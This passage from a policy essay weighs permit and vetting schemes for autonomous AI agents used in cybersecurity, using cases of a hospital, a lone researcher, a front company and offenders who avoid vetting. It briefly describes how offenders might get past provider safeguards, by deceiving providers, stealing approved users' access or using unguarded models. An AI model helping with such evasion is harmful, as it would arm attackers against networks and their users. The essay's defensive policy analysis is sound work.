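A hospital might want an agent to watch its network at night and disconnect any computer that an intruder has taken over. The hospital is easy to identify and can prove that it controls most of its network. Outside companies may run some of its systems, such as patient records, and each would have to agree before the agent could act there. A permit could let the agent disconnect office laptops on its own but require human approval for anything connected to a patient.

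The hospital would get part of the protection on the first day and more as its suppliers replied. The permit would not stop the agent from disconnecting the wrong laptop. An intruder who took over the hospital's account would also get an agent permitted to run all night, although the agent could reach only systems on the hospital's list.

A small hospital might have nobody who could write the application. Money for training and technical support would help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to both, and to subsidised access for essential services.

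### The lone researcher

Vetting based on organisations tends to turn away people such as self-employed researchers who look for flaws in open-source software. OpenAI does not let individuals apply for Red, and jakubfras, whom the company admitted, warns in *OpenAI Daybreak Explained* that passing the identity check does not guarantee access to specialised models.

The researcher would fare better under a permit based on which systems the agent can reach. Someone who tests a copy of a program on their own computer needs nobody's consent to use that computer, so the permit could be automatic. Testing a company's live website would require the company's agreement. Many companies publish terms inviting researchers to look for flaws, and those terms could count as agreement. The researcher could not test the sites of companies that had not agreed, which would prevent some useful work but also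 some illegal break-ins.

This case shows a weakness in the design, because a flaw in a copy of a program usually exists in the original too. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and reported them to Google. A criminal could do the same research in a sealed environment and then attack Chrome users by other means. Limits on where an agent can connect do not control what its user does with the results. The provider would still need safeguards on the model itself, and would have to decide separately who may have them relaxed.

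### The front company

An offender could well pass an identity check by registering a company, finding a director with a clean record and saying that the company tests clients' security. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that Nvidia's chips had reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing about this. If the allegations are true, a front company got past a seller with strong legal reasons to check. One congressman suspected that Nvidia had not wanted to know. AI providers also earn money from the customers they vet, so they too could be tempted not to look closely.

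The front company proves that it controls some rented servers and gets an automatic permit. Its agent can run for days, but it cannot connect to a victim's private network. The offender could add that network to the list only if the victim placed the provider's code there or the offender broke in first. The permit therefore limits the damage even though the vetting has failed.

Crimes that need only the offender's own systems would be harder to prevent. The propaganda operation that published nearly 9,000 articles on fake news sites could have complied with such a permit, because it controlled the sites. Catching it would depend on monitoring what the agent wrote. The provider would at least have complete logs and a payment record, though the named director might know very little.

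### Wrong decisions and long waits

Stricter vetting would keep out more offenders but also many more honest users. Suppose 10,000 organisations need individual review, and 50 of them are fronts for offenders. If reviewers refuse 60% of the fronts and 10% of the honest applicants, they turn away 30 fronts and 995 honest organisations, and 20 fronts get permits. If they instead refuse 80% of the fronts and 30% of the honest applicants, they stop ten more fronts but also turn away another 1,990 honest organisations.

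These rates are invented, but honest applicants would almost certainly far outnumber fronts. So it seems better to keep the identity check fairly simple and put more effort into limiting and monitoring what permit holders can do. The exception is a permit that could let one bad applicant do enormous harm.

A queue would cause further errors. Suppose 90% of 200,000 applicants qualify for automatic permits and the other 20,000 each need six hours of review. That is 120,000 hours of work, which would take 60 reviewers one year or 20 reviewers three years. With 20 reviewers, renewals would take up nearly all their time from the second year onwards if each took as long as a first application.

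Even the FAA's 90-day target would be slow for AI. If the length of tasks that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 75% in 90 days, so a reviewer could decide based on an outdated idea of what the agent can do. While waiting, the hospital would have to staff its hourly check-ins or go without overnight protection. The offender could apply months in advance under several company names, or attack without a permit. Standard conditions would shorten the wait, as they did for police drones in 2025, but an unusual applicant like the researcher would benefit least.

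### Offenders who never apply

The main objection to vetting operators is that offenders can stay outside the system. This objection is nearly decisive for drones, because a smuggler loses nothing by avoiding both waivers and the staff checks proposed in Part 108.

An offender who stays outside a provider's programme does lose access to some capabilities, because the provider controls the model. For users without approval, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all the advanced hacking requests that the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed. To get the same help, an offender has to deceive the provider, steal an approved user's access or wait for an alternative. Vetting can therefore make the crime harder to commit, which raises c, even for people who never apply.

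Vetting users before giving them a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks is more likely to reduce misuse than vetting them before letting an ordinary agent run unattended for ten hours. Someone with an open-weight model needs only a short program to keep an agent running all night, so an offender gains little from a permit to do so. An offender who was refused the more capable model would find it harder to replace.

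The advantage may not last long. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, offenders could have an alternative to Mythos Preview by June 2027. To preserve the advantage, providers would then have to keep vetting users for newer, more capable models.
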